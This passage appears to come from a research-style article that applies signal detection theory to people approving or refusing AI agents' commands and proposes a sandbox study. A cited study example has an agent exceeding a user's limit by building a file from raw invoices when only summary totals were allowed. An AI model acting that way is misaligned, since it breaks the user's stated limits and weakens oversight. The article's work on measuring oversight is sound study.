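- **Sensitivity**, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), is how well the person tells dangerous commands from harmless ones.
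- **The criterion**, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], reflects the person's general readiness to refuse. A higher value means more reluctance.

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person refuses both kinds of command equally often. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for separating the two measures because people with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of error.

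Suppose the hit rate is the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked, and the false-alarm rate is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use. Since z(13.6%) is about −1.10 and z(3%) is about −1.88, sensitivity (d′) is 0.78 and the criterion is about 1.5. This example shows only the method and doesn't measure anyone's sensitivity, because the two rates come from different people doing different work.

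Telling people to be more careful also makes them refuse more harmless commands. With the same d′ and a criterion of 0, a person would catch about 65% of the dangerous commands and refuse about 35% of the harmless ones.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both rates in the same people. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Some requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps. In one example, the user lets the agent send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send that. Four groups of 20 saw different screens, and the last two columns follow from the published rates:

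| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| The exact action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

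People with more informative screens distinguished the requests better, but they were also more willing to refuse. They would have refused about 67% of the unsafe requests if only the criterion had changed between the top and bottom rows, and about 55% if only d′ had changed. So roughly two thirds of the improvement came from a greater willingness to refuse. The unsafe approval rate alone would not show this. The median decision took 33 seconds with the better screen and 16 with the short description.

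These values come from pooled decisions, so they don't describe a typical individual. Also, unsafe requests don't make up half of an agent's requests in normal work. People who approved each action in Yan's experiment blocked 60% of overreaching actions and 6% of required ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. Sensitivity depends on how hard the commands are to judge, so the studies don't show which group was more careful.

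A high criterion isn't a fault in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold when people check AI work. Adapted to approval prompts, it is:

best threshold = (harmless commands ÷ dangerous commands) × (what is at stake on a harmless command ÷ what is at stake on a dangerous one)

The threshold is how strong the evidence of danger must be before the person should refuse. In the illustration it is about 3.2, meaning the evidence must be about 3.2 times as likely if the command is dangerous as if it is harmless. If five commands in 1,000 are dangerous, harmless ones outnumber them 199 to 1, and a threshold of 3.2 is best when a dangerous command has about 62 times as much at stake as a harmless one. Someone who could lose irreplaceable photographs should probably be much more willing to refuse.

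Small samples are a problem because they can produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one trial, so five catches out of five become 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Anthropic's experiment used one dangerous command per person, which is too few to score individuals with any correction.

### A study linking belief to behaviour

Wrong mental models can cause mistakes with other security tools. In Raja's thesis, *Towards improving the usability of personal firewalls*, inaccurate ideas of how the Vista firewall worked contributed significantly to configuration errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, comprehension rose from 57% with the barest screen to 82% with the best one, while approvals of unsafe requests fell. But a new screen may change behaviour in other ways, such as by slowing people down, and nobody in that study had a sandbox to rely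 on.

A stronger study would randomly assign developers to four groups, two with a sandbox and two without. In one group of each pair, every approval prompt would include a line describing what the sandbox restricts or stating that there is no sandbox. The other two groups would see the same prompts without that line. Auto-allow would stay off so that the sandbox adds protection without also removing prompts.

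Every participant would work on a project in a virtual machine supplied by the researchers, with a bonus for keeping the project's files intact. Test prompts would include requests to delete files outside the project, which the sandbox would block, and requests to delete unsaved work inside it, which the sandbox would allow. The researchers would measure participants' predictions about what would stop each action, their approvals of harmless and dangerous commands, and the harm they let through. An approved deletion would count as harm only if the group's setup wouldn't have stopped it. Half the participants would answer the prediction questions before working and half afterwards, in case the questions make people think about sandboxes.

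The idea under test is that wrong mental models cause careless approval.

| Comparison | Result that would support the idea | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox off, with and without the line | The line corrects beliefs, and people approve fewer deletions outside the project | The line corrects beliefs, but approvals stay the same |
| Sandbox on, with and without the line | People who learn of the sandbox approve more of the deletions it would block | Beliefs change, but approvals don't |
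| Sandbox off, dangerous and harmless commands | Refusals rise mainly for deletions outside the project | Refusals rise equally for everything, as they would after any warning |
| Sandbox off, no line, grouped by belief | People who wrongly think they have a sandbox approve more deletions outside the project | They approve no more than people who know they don't |

The comparison that groups people by belief is the weakest, because inattentive people may both misunderstand their setup and approve carelessly. The other comparisons rely on random assignment. If the line doesn't change people's predictions, the study can't test the idea, because their beliefs were the same with and without the line.

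With the sandbox on, approving more deletions outside the project would be sensible reliance and would add no harm. If people also approved more deletions inside the project, the line would have caused overtrust, which the harm measure would show.

The study would need more people than Hossain and colleagues had. If 70% of one group and 50% of another would approve a dangerous deletion, about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two most informative screens in Hossain and colleagues' study differed by only 8 points. Detecting a gap that small would take about 450 independent decisions per group, and they had 120 decisions from 20 people.
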